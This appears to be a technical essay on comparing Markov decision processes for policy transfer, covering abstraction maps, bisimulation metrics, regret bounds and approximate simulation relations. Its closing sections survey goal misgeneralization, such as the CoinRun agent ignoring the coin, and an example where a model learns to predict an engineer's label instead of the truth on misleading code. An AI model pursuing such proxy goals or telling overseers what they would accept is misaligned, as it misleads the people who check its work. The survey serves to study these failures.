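One map has more control granularity than another if it allows every derived policy the other allows, plus some others. Vereecken and colleagues prove that this is the same as being finer, meaning that it merges fewer states. They also prove that if one map allows strictly better policies than a second map, the second must merge two states that a better policy treats differently.

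Consider the map that drops the coin from the coin corridor and keeps the cell number. A derived policy can safely turn back at either end, since an episode that continues there must have its coin at the other end. In the middle, it has to go right with the same probability $p$ wherever the coin is. With the coin on the right, the value of the middle cell is

$$v = p + (1 - p) \times 0.81\, v.$$

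With $p = 0.5$, the value is 0.84 for either position of the coin. This is the best possible average, though an agent that can use the coin's position earns 1. With $p = 1$, the value is 1 if the coin is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and with $p = 0$ these values are swapped. None of these derived policies is at least as good as the others in every state, so the map has no single best one.

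A coarse map can still leave the optimal policy available. For example, dropping the lamp from the lamp corridor merges states in which the same action is best.

To transfer a policy between two tasks, Vereecken and colleagues map both tasks to a shared set of abstract states. The transfer cover is the set of states in the new task whose abstract state also occurs in the old task. The old policy determines what to do only in those states. The table compares three ways of mapping the coin corridor to M, again with the agent starting in the middle. M's agent never has to act in cell 3, so the second row assumes that its policy has an unused entry, "right", for that cell.

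| Map | Transfer cover | What "always go right" becomes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only the states with the coin on the right | 3 of 6 states | "Right" if the coin is on the right, otherwise undecided | 0.5 to 1, depending on what the agent learns for the rest |
| Drop the coin | 6 of 6 | Always go right | 0.5 |
| Reflect | 6 of 6 | Go to the coin | 1 |

The top two rows show the usual trade-off. Declaring more states equivalent enlarges the transfer cover, but the policy may then be wrong in the added states. Vereecken and colleagues conclude that no map maximises both cover and value except in trivial cases, such as when the new task is part of the old one. The reflection map maximises both because the coin corridor happens to be symmetrical. It swaps left and right, so it falls outside their framework as it stands, but renaming the actions "towards the reward" and "away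 from the reward" in both corridors makes it fit.

Vereecken and colleagues build their own maps by describing each state by its possible futures. Two states match if every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same expected outcomes from both, where an outcome is an event that affects the reward, such as reaching the goal. They tried this on 660 small tasks, each a grid of six cells with a goal and up to two obstacles. The tasks had 2,544 states in total, but only 370 with different futures. Using sequences of three moves instead of six reduced this number to 217, so more states match across tasks, but an optimal policy may no longer be available.

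This test can be too strict. Two of the grids have the same start and goal cells, but only one has obstacles. The best policy for the grid with obstacles would also work in the other. But from every starting point, the obstacles change the result of some sequence of moves, so no states match and the transfer cover is empty. An empty cover doesn't prove that behaviour can't carry over. Splitting tasks into subtasks can help. Three larger grids had no matching states when compared as whole tasks, but two of them contained a corridor to walk up, and every state within that subtask had a match.

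The test can also be too lenient when events are random. In one of Vereecken and colleagues' examples, both tasks begin with a choice between actions a and b, and b earns 1 and ends the episode. In the old task, a leads to a state where either action earns 1 on average, so a and b are equally good first moves. In the new task, a leads at random to one of two states. In each state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 0, but which action earns 2 depends on the state. Any fixed sequence of actions still earns 1 on average, so the starting states match. But an agent that carries over the choice of b earns only 1, when it could earn 2 by choosing a and then checking which state it reached before acting again.

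Vereecken and colleagues prove that this can't happen if both tasks are plannable, meaning that a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as any policy that reacts to events. All deterministic tasks are plannable. For tasks with randomness, the analyst should compare what happens when agents react to events, because replaying the same recorded actions in both environments would miss the difference.

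### Why the dynamics must constrain the map

Lifting relies on the functions $g_s$, which match actions state by state. If M and N have the same number of actions and the analyst can choose these functions freely, the analyst can make any deterministic policy for N match any deterministic policy for M, whatever $f$ is. In each state $s$, the analyst matches the action N's agent takes to the action M's agent takes in $f(s)$, then pairs the remaining actions in any order.

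For example, let N be a second copy of M, and suppose its agent always goes left. Swapping left and right in every cell makes this policy a lifted version of "always go right". The two policies match perfectly, even though one agent earns 0.9 from cell 1 and the other earns nothing. Matching is slightly more constrained for stochastic policies, because relabelling actions only rearranges their probabilities. A policy that goes right with probability 0.9 can match one that goes left with probability 0.9, but not one that goes each way with probability 0.5.

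This map violates the homomorphism conditions because it matches moving left from cell 2, which earns 0, with moving right from cell 2, which earns 1. The reflection map also swaps actions, but only where the rewards and transitions swap too.

The dynamics may still allow several exact maps, as in the square room with the goal in the centre. The analyst must then choose one before seeing the policies.

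The same applies to the transfer cover. An analyst who sees that two policies disagree in some states could leave those states out of the map and report perfect agreement on the rest. In the coin corridor, this would turn "always go right" from a failure into a complete success. A reported match should include the size of the cover and the reason for leaving states out.

### One policy for many problems

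Sometimes there is no second trained agent, and the question is whether M's policy would solve N if someone used it there unchanged. Bonet and Geffner, in *Policies that Generalize*, give conditions for this. Their problems have goals instead of rewards, and each action has a set of possible results without probabilities. The agent chooses its action from what it observes, which may not identify the state. A function $h$ from the states of N to the states of M is a reduction if it meets five conditions:

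1. Every action available in $h(s)$ is also available in $s$.
2. The agent observes the same thing in $s$ and in $h(s)$.
3. If an action available in $h(s)$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$ in N, it can lead from $h(s)$ to $h(s')$ in M.
4. Starting states of N map to starting states of M.
5. States of N that are not goals map to states of M that are not goals.

Agre and Horswill left the last condition out of simple reduction. The condition on transitions works in only one direction, so M can allow results that never occur in N. This lets the mapping merge many more states than a homomorphism could.

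Bonet and Geffner's simplest example is a counter that has to reach zero. The agent can add 1 or subtract 1, and it observes only whether the counter is positive. A reduction merges all the positive numbers into one state. In that state, subtracting 1 may lead to zero or leave the counter positive. The policy "subtract while positive" solves both this two-state problem and the original problem for a counter of any size.

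A reduction alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the counter has a fault, so that subtracting 1 from 1 resets it to its maximum. The same function is still a reduction, because the reset leads from one positive number to another, which M allows. But the policy solves the two-state problem only if subtraction eventually reaches zero, and with the faulty counter it never does.

Bonet and Geffner call a run fair if any action taken infinitely often in the same state produces each of its possible results infinitely often. They prove that M's policy solves N if the reduction turns every fair run of the policy in N into a fair run in M. Showing that the policy always stops in N is also sufficient, and often easier. A correct counter passes this test because the number keeps falling.

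Bonet and Geffner also show how to generalise from one small case. A robot has to clean a row of cells and can sense whether its cell is dirty and whether it is at the end of the row. Its policy is to clean the cell if it is dirty and otherwise move right. A row of ten cells has 10,240 states. They reduce it to a row of two cells, which has 8 states, by adding the possibility that a move to the right fails and leaves the robot in a clean or dirty cell. The policy solves the two-cell row and always stops, so it solves rows of every length with any pattern of dirt.

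In this proof, the reduction only has to hold for actions that the policy takes, because the question is whether one known policy works. A map checked only for one policy's actions is much weaker evidence when comparing two policies, since it may be wrong for the actions the other policy takes.

The conditions don't restrict how long the agent takes, so they don't guarantee an equal return. They also require both problems to use the same actions and observations. As Bonet and Geffner point out, a policy for stacking blocks won't carry over to other blocks if its actions refer to particular blocks by name. Descriptions centred on the agent, such as "the block in front of me", avoid this problem, as does "towards the coin" in the coin corridor.

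### Comparing mechanisms instead of behaviour

Stricter containment would require the second agent to run the first agent's program as part of its own. This requirement has a precise definition for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols along a tape.

Let A be a small Turing machine and B a larger one. Each transition is labeled with the symbol read, the symbol written and the direction of the move. A simulation embedding is a relation between the states of A and the states of B that meets two conditions. First, the initial state of A is related to some state of B. Second, if $p$ is related to $q$, then for every transition of A from $p$ to $p'$, B has a transition with the same label from $q$ to a state related to $p'$.

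B then contains a block of instructions that runs A from start to finish without a break. A weaker version, which is more realistic for an agent that has to share a computer or a world with other processes, lets B do other things between A's steps or abandon A partway through.

For the strict version, efficient algorithms for checking simulations should also find embeddings, but they find only copies of A as it was written. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two halting machines compute the same function. Searching B for anything equivalent to A is therefore impossible in general.

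Neither kind of containment implies the other. A planning program and a lookup table can have the same policy, although neither contains the other's instructions. Conversely, B could contain a complete copy of A that it never runs, because the definition doesn't require B to reach the state where A begins. In the weaker version, the steps in between could also overwrite A's tape, so that B follows A's instructions but gets different results.

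Neural networks have no list of instructions to read, so researchers compare them with algorithms by intervening on the networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, in which an alignment matches parts of a network's internal activity to the variables of an algorithm. Changing one of those parts should affect the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output. In one example, a network trained to solve a simple reasoning task showed no sign of the algorithm in its weights, but researchers could learn a translation of its activity that matched the algorithm.

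The translation raises the same problem as free relabelling of actions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, complex translations achieved over 80% accuracy on intervention tests even for untrained networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem and accepts that intervention tests don't rule out such trivial matches if the translation is completely unconstrained, although some philosophers had expected them to.

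The proof doesn't hold if only linear translations are allowed, but that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. When environments are compared, the transition probabilities and rewards constrain the map independently of either agent. Researchers who compare mechanisms have no equally independent constraint, so they should at least run the same test on an untrained network as a baseline.

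## Measuring the error of an inexact map

The variant lamp corridor, where a lit lamp makes one in ten moves to the right fail, has no exact map onto M. But an agent that ignores the lamp and always goes right loses no reward by doing so. When no exact map exists, the analyst needs to know how much reward an agent can lose because of the mismatch. A bisimulation metric measures the mismatch as a distance between states, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows with differences in their rewards and dynamics.

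### The bisimulation metric

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup proposed such a metric in 2004 for states of a single process. For states $s$ and $t$, the version used here is

$$d(s, t) = \max_a \Big\{ |r(s, a) - r(t, a)| + \gamma\, W\big(p(\cdot \mid s, a),\, p(\cdot \mid t, a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is a discounted transport distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other if moving a unit of probability from $s'$ to $t'$ costs $d(s', t')$:

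$$W(P, Q; d) = \min_w \sum_{s', t'} w(s', t')\, d(s', t').$$

The weights $w$ must add up to $P(s')$ and $Q(t')$, as in a simulation. But while a simulation allows weights only between related states, the transport distance allows them between any two states and multiplies each weight by the distance between those states.

Since $d$ appears on both sides, a program starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle.

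Consider the two versions of cell 2 in the variant lamp corridor. Moving left has the same result from both, so it contributes nothing. Moving right earns 0.9 on average if the lamp is lit and 1 if it is dark. With probability 0.1, it also leaves the agent with the lit lamp in cell 2, when it would have reached cell 3 in the dark. Cells 2 and 3 are about 0.99 apart, because the agent can still earn a reward in cell 2 but not in cell 3. The distance is therefore

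$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.99 \approx 0.19.$$

The best values of the two states differ by only 0.01, because an agent whose move fails usually collects the reward a step later and so loses $0.1 - 0.09$. The metric adds these two numbers instead of subtracting them because it takes the absolute value of each difference.

### Distances between two processes

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same formula to a state $x$ of M and a state $s$ of N:

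$$d(x, s) = \max_a \Big\{ |r_M(x, a) - r_N(s, a)| + \gamma\, W\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x, a),\, p_N(\cdot \mid s, a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

The processes must have the same discount factor and the same actions. Their rewards should also be in the same units, because a difference in units would count as a difference in behaviour.

Earlier work combined both processes into one large process and used the original metric. For the three states of M and the six of N, that means a table of 81 distances, compared with 18 for the generalized metric. Tao and colleagues also prove a triangle inequality across processes. If K is a third process, the distance from a state of M to a state of N is at most the distance from the first state to any state of K plus the distance from that state of K to the state of N. An analyst can therefore measure the error of a simplification in stages.

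After $n$ rounds of the calculation, the remaining error is at most $\gamma^n \bar R / (1 - \gamma)$, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference in reward between any state of M and any state of N under the same action. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar R = 1$, 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

The metric limits how much the best values can differ:

$$|V_M^*(x) - V_N^*(s)| \le d(x, s).$$

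The proof is by induction on the number of moves left. Suppose the bound holds with one move fewer. For each action, the best returns from $x$ and $s$ after taking that action differ by at most the difference in reward plus the discounted difference in expected later value. The weights pair up the next states, and the values within each pair differ by at most the distance between the two states, so the expected later values differ by at most $W$. When the best action is chosen on each side, the returns differ by at most the largest difference for any single action.

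The table applies this to the variant lamp corridor, using the map that drops the lamp. The on-policy distance, defined below, compares the processes only under the policy "always go right".

| State of N | Distance from the matching cell of M | On-policy distance | True difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, lit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| Cell 1, dark | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Cell 2, lit | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
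| Cell 2, dark | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

Moving right from "cell 2, dark" has the same result as in M, but the distance is still 0.41. The formula uses the worst action at every step, so the distance comes from an absurd plan of going left to cell 1, pushing against the wall until the lamp is lit, and then going right. One time in ten, the agent in N is still in cell 1 after that last move, while the agent in M has reached cell 2. The distance between those two states is about 1.89, because the formula counts M's reward on the next move and N's later reward as two separate differences.

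Comparing the processes directly still gives a tighter bound on the error in value than measuring distances inside N. The largest distance between two states of N that the map merges is 0.19. An earlier theorem multiplies this distance by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which gives a bound of 3.8. Tao and colleagues prove that half of this, 1.9, is enough, and their direct comparison lowers the bound to 0.50, compared with a true error of 0.014.

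### From distance to regret

As the coin corridor showed, similar values don't guarantee that a policy carries over. In 2010, Pablo Castro and Doina Precup used distances between processes to study policy transfer. According to Tao and colleagues, Castro and Precup's bound covers only the optimal policy of M, and it reflects the effect of transferring one action rather than following the policy from then on.

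Tao and colleagues give a bound for any policy $\pi$ of M and any map $f$ from N to M. Let $D$ be the largest distance between a state of N and its counterpart in M, and let $e$ be the largest regret of $\pi$ from any state of M. The regret of the lifted policy, from any state of N, is at most

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma} D + \frac{1 + \gamma}{1 - \gamma}\, e.$$

The first term covers the mismatch between the environments and the second covers the faults the policy already had in M. To derive the bound, take a state $s$ of N with counterpart $x = f(s)$ and split the regret into three gaps:

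$$V_N^*(s) - V_N^\pi(s) \le |V_N^*(s) - V_M^*(x)| + |V_M^*(x) - V_M^\pi(x)| + |V_M^\pi(x) - V_N^\pi(s)|.$$

The first gap is at most $D$, by the bound on values, and the second is at most $e$. For the third, replace the policy's values after the first move with the best possible values. If $L$ is the largest regret in N, this replacement changes the result by at most $\gamma e$ in M and $\gamma L$ in N, and the gap that remains is at most $D$. Adding everything up gives

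$$L \le 2D + (1 + \gamma)e + \gamma L,$$

and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $20D + 19e$. In the variant lamp corridor, $D$ is about 0.50 and $e = 0$, because "always go right" is optimal in M, so the bound is about 10. The true regret is 0. No policy in that corridor can have a regret above 1, so the bound gives no useful information about this policy.

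The second term is also pessimistic. In the original lamp corridor, the map is exact and the coin-tossing policy has a regret of 0.25 from cell 1 in both processes. The bound for N is about 4.8, which is 19 times the actual regret.

Choosing the nearest state of M for each state of N makes $D$ as small as possible. In the variant lamp corridor, this rule produces the map that drops the lamp, so the metric can help find a map as well as evaluate one.

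### Comparing the processes under one policy

The on-policy version of the metric avoids the absurd plans by replacing the maximum over actions with the policy's average:

$$d_\pi(x, s) = |r_M^\pi(x) - r_N^\pi(s)| + \gamma\, W\big(p_M^\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, p_N^\pi(\cdot \mid s);\, d_\pi\big).$$

Here $r^\pi$ and $p^\pi$ are the expected reward and the transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy. This distance bounds the difference between the policy's values in M and in N. For "always go right" in the variant lamp corridor, the largest on-policy distance is 0.25, half the ordinary distance. The true difference is only 0.014. The on-policy distance is larger because it, too, counts a delayed reward twice.

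The on-policy distance allows a tighter bound on regret, since it limits the third gap directly:

$$V_N^*(s) - V_N^\pi(s) \le d(x, s) + \big(V_M^*(x) - V_M^\pi(x)\big) + d_\pi(x, s).$$

This bound follows from Tao and colleagues' two bounds on values and doesn't divide by $1 - \gamma$. In "cell 1, lit" it gives $0.50 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The best possible return from that state is 0.89, so the bound rules out a little. But the analyst needs the policy first, so the bound can't help to choose a training environment.

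### Environments with different actions

The ordinary metric compares actions by name, so it treats the two halves of the coin corridor as very different. The distance between cell 2 of M and the middle cell with the coin on the left is 1.81, even though the reflection map is exact.

The lax version compares pairs of a state and an action. For action $b$ in state $x$ of M and action $a$ in state $s$ of N, let

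$$\Delta\big((x, b), (s, a)\big) = |r_M(x, b) - r_N(s, a)| + \gamma\, W\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x, b),\, p_N(\cdot \mid s, a);\, d\big).$$

The distance between the states is then

$$d(x, s) = \max\Big\{ \max_b \min_a \Delta,\; \max_a \min_b \Delta \Big\}.$$

The lax distance matches every action of either process with the closest action in the other, then takes the distance of the worst match. Under the reflection map, every lax distance in the coin corridor is 0. In the variant lamp corridor, the largest mapped distance falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

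The bound on regret also holds for lax distances if an action map $g$ sends each action of M to its closest match in every state of N. Tao and colleagues use one $g$ for all states, which is impossible in the coin corridor because left and right swap only when the coin is on the left. But their proof considers each state separately, so it also applies to functions that match actions differently in each state.

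The lax metric is symmetric, so useful options that only N has add to the distance. In the jump corridor, the jump's closest match in M is pushing left against the wall, which gives a distance of 1.81. The bound on regret is then about 36, although the lifted policy "always go right" has a regret of only 0.1. A one-way simulation suits this pair better.

### Estimating the distance from data

If M and N have the same states, Tao and colleagues offer a shortcut that avoids transport problems. It uses total variation, written TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance from any state of M to the same state of N is at most

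$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \max_{s, a} \Big\{ |r_M(s, a) - r_N(s, a)| + \frac{\gamma \bar R}{1 - \gamma}\, \mathrm{TV}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid s, a),\, p_N(\cdot \mid s, a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The original lamp corridor has the same states as the variant and is bisimilar to M, so it can stand in for M. In "cell 2, lit", moving right has a reward difference of 0.1 and a total variation of 0.1. The expression in braces is $0.1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the distance is at most 10 and the regret at most 200. The shortcut is easy to calculate but 20 times looser than the transport distance, because it weights all misplaced probability by the largest possible distance between states.

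Tao and colleagues use this shortcut to work out how much data an analyst needs when the transition probabilities are unknown and the rewards are known. To estimate every distance with an error below $\varepsilon$ and a confidence of $1 - \alpha$, each action in each state needs at least

$$K \ge \ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\, \frac{\gamma^2 \bar R^2 |S|^2}{2 \varepsilon^2 (1 - \gamma)^4}$$

samples, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the process. For the six states of the variant lamp corridor, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 54 million samples per action and state. The true requirement is far lower. About 3,500 attempts with the lamp lit are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.01.

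The proof also applies the confidence level to each transition probability separately, so the formula gives too few samples for 95% confidence in all 72 probabilities in N at once. That would require dividing $\alpha$ by 72, which roughly doubles the number of samples.

All these results get worse as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99, the largest mapped distance in the variant lamp corridor rises to 1.55, the bound on regret to about 311, and the sample requirement to about 650 billion. The policy "always go right" still has no regret. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest developing a separate metric for tasks where the goal is to maximize average reward per step.

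### Tests on random and real environments

Tao and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to half the states. They ran 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound was above the true regret in every trial, as the theorem guarantees. Tests on randomly generated environments don't show how useful the bound would be for two environments designed to be similar.

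The same trials included an older measure by Jinhua Song and colleagues from 2016, which combines the distances between individual states into a single number for two whole processes. This number failed to bound the regret, but it may still be useful for comparing tasks. García, Visús and Fernández (2022), in *A taxonomy for similarity metrics between Markov decision processes*, report that in Song and colleagues' experiments, the version that combined the distances by optimal transport filtered out dissimilar tasks and so avoided transfers that would have made learning worse. Another version, which used the largest distance from any state to its nearest match in the other process, did not.

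A follow-up from December 2025, Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, makes the lax distance the standard definition. (Its printed formula has one minimum and maximum in the wrong order, which would give a state a positive distance from itself.) The follow-up also extends the regret bound to any action map $g$, including a poor one:

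$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \Big( \max_s d(f(s), s) + \max_{s, b} \Delta\big((f(s), b), (s, g(b))\big) + (1 + \gamma)\, e \Big).$$

The middle term is the part of the bound that comes from matching actions badly. If $g$ always picks the closest match, this term is no larger than the first, and we recover the earlier bound.

In new trials on random MDPs, the true regret never exceeded $2D$, which is the first term of the earlier bound without the division by $1 - \gamma$. Tao and colleagues present this as an observation, without a proof. A bound of $2D$ would be a large improvement, but in the variant lamp corridor it is still 0.96, and the largest possible regret there is 1.

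The follow-up also tests the metric on a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. Tao and colleagues used recordings from the network to build hundreds of candidate simulators and calculated each one's distance from the real network. They then trained an agent in each simulator and ran its policy on the network. Regret, measured as the data throughput lost relative to the best policy, rose roughly linearly with distance. Total variation showed a similar trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly.

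This is better evidence for the metric than the random trials, because it shows that the distance can rank simulators before anyone trains an agent in them. But all the simulators were models of the same network, so the ranking may be less reliable for simulators that differ in more ways. The method leaves out states with too few recordings and discards recorded moves into those states, so the distance could look small for a simulator that is wrong mainly about rare events.

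### Approximate simulation relations

Some tasks have no natural reward. An engineer may only want to know how likely a room is to stay within a temperature range for half an hour. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* handles such questions with two separate tolerances, $\varepsilon$ for what the processes produce and $\delta$ for their transition probabilities. Each state has an output, such as a temperature. A relation between the states of M and N is an $\varepsilon, \delta$-approximate simulation if it meets three conditions:

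1. Related states have outputs that differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. For every action of M in a related pair, N has an action, possibly a random mixture, such that weights can pair up the next states and leave them related with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
3. The starting states are related with probability at least $1 - \delta$ under a similar pairing.

With both tolerances at 0, this is an exact simulation that compares outputs instead of rewards.

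The relation can also turn a controller for M into one for N. The new controller keeps track of an imaginary state of M, as in an exact simulation. If the real and imaginary states stop being related, a fallback controller takes over. The guarantee counts every such case as a failure, so it holds whatever the fallback does.

Let $E$ be an event that depends on the outputs over $T$ steps, such as "the temperature stays in range". Let $E^-$ be the stricter version that leaves a margin of $\varepsilon$, and $E^+$ the looser version that allows an extra $\varepsilon$. Under the two controllers,

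$$P_M(E^-) - \eta \;\le\; P_N(E) \;\le\; P_M(E^+) + \eta, \qquad \eta = 1 - (1 - \delta)^{T + 1}.$$

For the variant lamp corridor, let the output be the cell number and relate states with the same cell number. Then $\varepsilon = 0$, and $\delta = 0.1$ because a lit lamp makes one in ten moves fail. In M, an agent that always goes right is certain to get from cell 1 to cell 3 in two moves. In N, the guaranteed probability is at least $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and the true probability is about 0.90. This guarantee is much more informative than a bound of 10 on a regret that can't exceed 1, but it weakens over time. After 22 steps, the guaranteed probability of an event that is certain in M is below 0.1.

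Tightening one tolerance can loosen the other. One case study reduced a five-variable model of an office building to two variables. The aim was to keep the indoor temperature within 0.5 degrees of its target for six five-minute steps. Setting $\delta = 0.1$ gave an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15 degrees, and tightening $\delta$ to 0.01 raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.20 degrees. The researchers chose the second pair and designed a controller to keep the simplified model within 0.30 degrees of the target.

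The full model was guaranteed to stay in range with a probability of at least 0.68. It did so in 99.9% of 100,000 simulated runs. Much of the gap comes from the safety margin, since the full model stayed within the narrower 0.30-degree range in only 86% of runs.

Another case study simplified a model of a two-room building by removing the outdoor temperature and all randomness. The tolerances were 0.16 degrees for the difference between the outputs and 0.073 for the probability of exceeding that difference at each step. Over 200 steps, these tolerances allow about 15 larger differences, and the simulation had four. After each one, the controller reset the simplified model's state to match the real one and continued.

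The main drawback of this method is that someone has to find a suitable relation and a way of translating actions. The building models were linear with normally distributed noise, so standard optimisation tools could help. Finding a good relation for less regular environments is still a research problem.

### Choosing a measure

An analyst who knows N's transition probabilities and already has a policy usually doesn't need a metric. Finding the policy's value takes one system of linear equations, and solving N gives the best value to compare it with. In the variant lamp corridor, this comparison gives the correct regret of 0. Calculating the metric takes more work, since every round requires solving a transport problem for each pair of states and each action.

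The metric is more useful before a policy exists, as in the choice among wireless simulators. García and colleagues divide measures of similarity into two groups. The first group compares the environments' states, actions, transitions or rewards, and the analyst can usually calculate these measures before any transfer. The second compares what agents learn or how much transfer helps, which is closer to what the analyst wants to know but requires at least some training in N. They conclude that there is probably no single best measure for every task and transfer method.

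Simpler measures can miss important differences. For example, comparing only the rewards of two mazes can show that the goal has moved but not how far. Another measure, compliance, is the average probability that one environment would produce the moves recorded in the other. If the probabilities of M are known, it needs only recordings from N. If an agent in the variant lamp corridor always goes right, M could have produced 95% of its moves, so the compliance is 0.95. Compliance is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the other 5% of moves matter.

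Published distances may also use different scales. García and colleagues give a version of the bisimulation metric that multiplies reward differences by $1 - c$, where $c$ acts as the discount factor. With $c = 0.9$, the distance of 0.50 in the variant lamp corridor becomes 0.05. This scaling doesn't make the environments more alike, and a bound on values or regret has to multiply the distance by 10 to undo it.

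A bound on regret is informative only if it is smaller than the largest regret that any policy could have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that largest regret is at most $1/(1 - \gamma)$ and often much lower. In the variant lamp corridor it is 1, so the bound $20D$ is useful only if $D$ is below 0.05. This would require moves under a lit lamp to fail less than about 0.8% of the time, instead of 10%.

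Distances can still rank maps when the bound is uninformative, but the ranking isn't always right. Suppose a constant map sends every state of the variant lamp corridor to cell 3 of M. Its largest distance is 1, twice that of the map that drops the lamp, so it correctly ranks as the worse of the two. But the jump corridor's map has a lax distance of 1.81, so it ranks below the constant map even though its lifted policy has a regret of 0.1. Under the constant map, a policy that is optimal in M could become "always go left", because nothing an agent does in cell 3 affects its return. That policy never reaches the reward and has a regret of 1.

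## What a match shows about how a trained agent will behave

The bounds on regret apply to a policy that someone has lifted from M to N. A trained agent has whatever policy its training produced. To conclude from a match with M's policy that the agent will do well in N, the analyst needs all of the following to be true:

1. M's policy does well in M.
2. The map preserves rewards and dynamics wherever the agent will go in N.
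3. The agent's policy matches M's policy in the states that the analyst tested.
4. The agent's policy also matches M's policy in the states that the analyst didn't test.

If all four hold, the theorem on lifted policies guarantees a good return in N. The analyst can check the first three by calculation or experiment. The fourth is a prediction about what training produced, which no theorem about maps covers.

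### Existence and selection

In the coin corridor, the agent has a choice to make in four states: cells 1 and 2 when the coin is on the right, and cells 2 and 3 when it is on the left. Suppose the coin is always on the right in training. Training then teaches the agent to go right from cells 1 and 2, but it never puts the agent in the other two states. Four deterministic policies are therefore optimal in training:

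| Coin on the left: move from the middle | Coin on the left: move from cell 3 | Return from the middle, coin on the right | Return from the middle, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |

The top row is "go to the coin" and the bottom row is "always go right". The theorem on lifted policies guarantees that "go to the coin" exists and is optimal in N, but not that training will produce it. Even a learning algorithm that always finds an optimal policy for its training environment could learn any of the four policies. Longer training doesn't help, because all four already earn the maximum.

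The same ambiguity can arise outside navigation tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two policies agree throughout training and differ on code that misleads the engineer.

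Knowing the agent's goal would remove only some of the ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. After training, the system chooses for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two models of the disease fit everything an observer could see in training. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

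Bellot and colleagues also derive when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer adds two probabilities from training. The first is the chance that a patient has the new blood pressure and a good outcome under the second treatment, and the second is the chance that a patient has that blood pressure and a bad outcome under the first. The observer could rule out the first treatment only if the sum were more than 1, and it is 0.6, so the observer can't. Neither probability can exceed the share of training patients who had that blood pressure, so the sum can pass 1 only if that blood pressure was common in training. For a coin position that never occurs in training, both probabilities are 0.

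### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In their formal definition, the agent earns little reward, but its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some other reward than by a policy with no goal. They say this can happen only if training is varied enough to produce robust abilities and some proxy correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, but they don't guarantee that an agent will misgeneralize.

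The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is the best-known case. How often such an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because it may touch the coin on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek the coin out, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

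Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where each chest needed a key and only opening chests earned a reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Even in training, collecting keys didn't match the true goal perfectly and was only a useful step towards it.

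In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young found that in their mazes, shape usually influenced an agent's later choices more than colour. A preference found in one set of environments and networks therefore may not hold in another.

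Still, what training selects isn't arbitrary. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. They also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. It predicted well even for types of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. This is direct evidence about selection, but getting it requires data on many agents trained in similar ways.

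### What training on regret repairs

Another response is to change the training so that it selects the right policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this in environments made up of many levels. In the coin corridor, a level is a position of the coin. They call a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. The level with the coin on the left is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 1, because "always go right" has a regret of 1 there.

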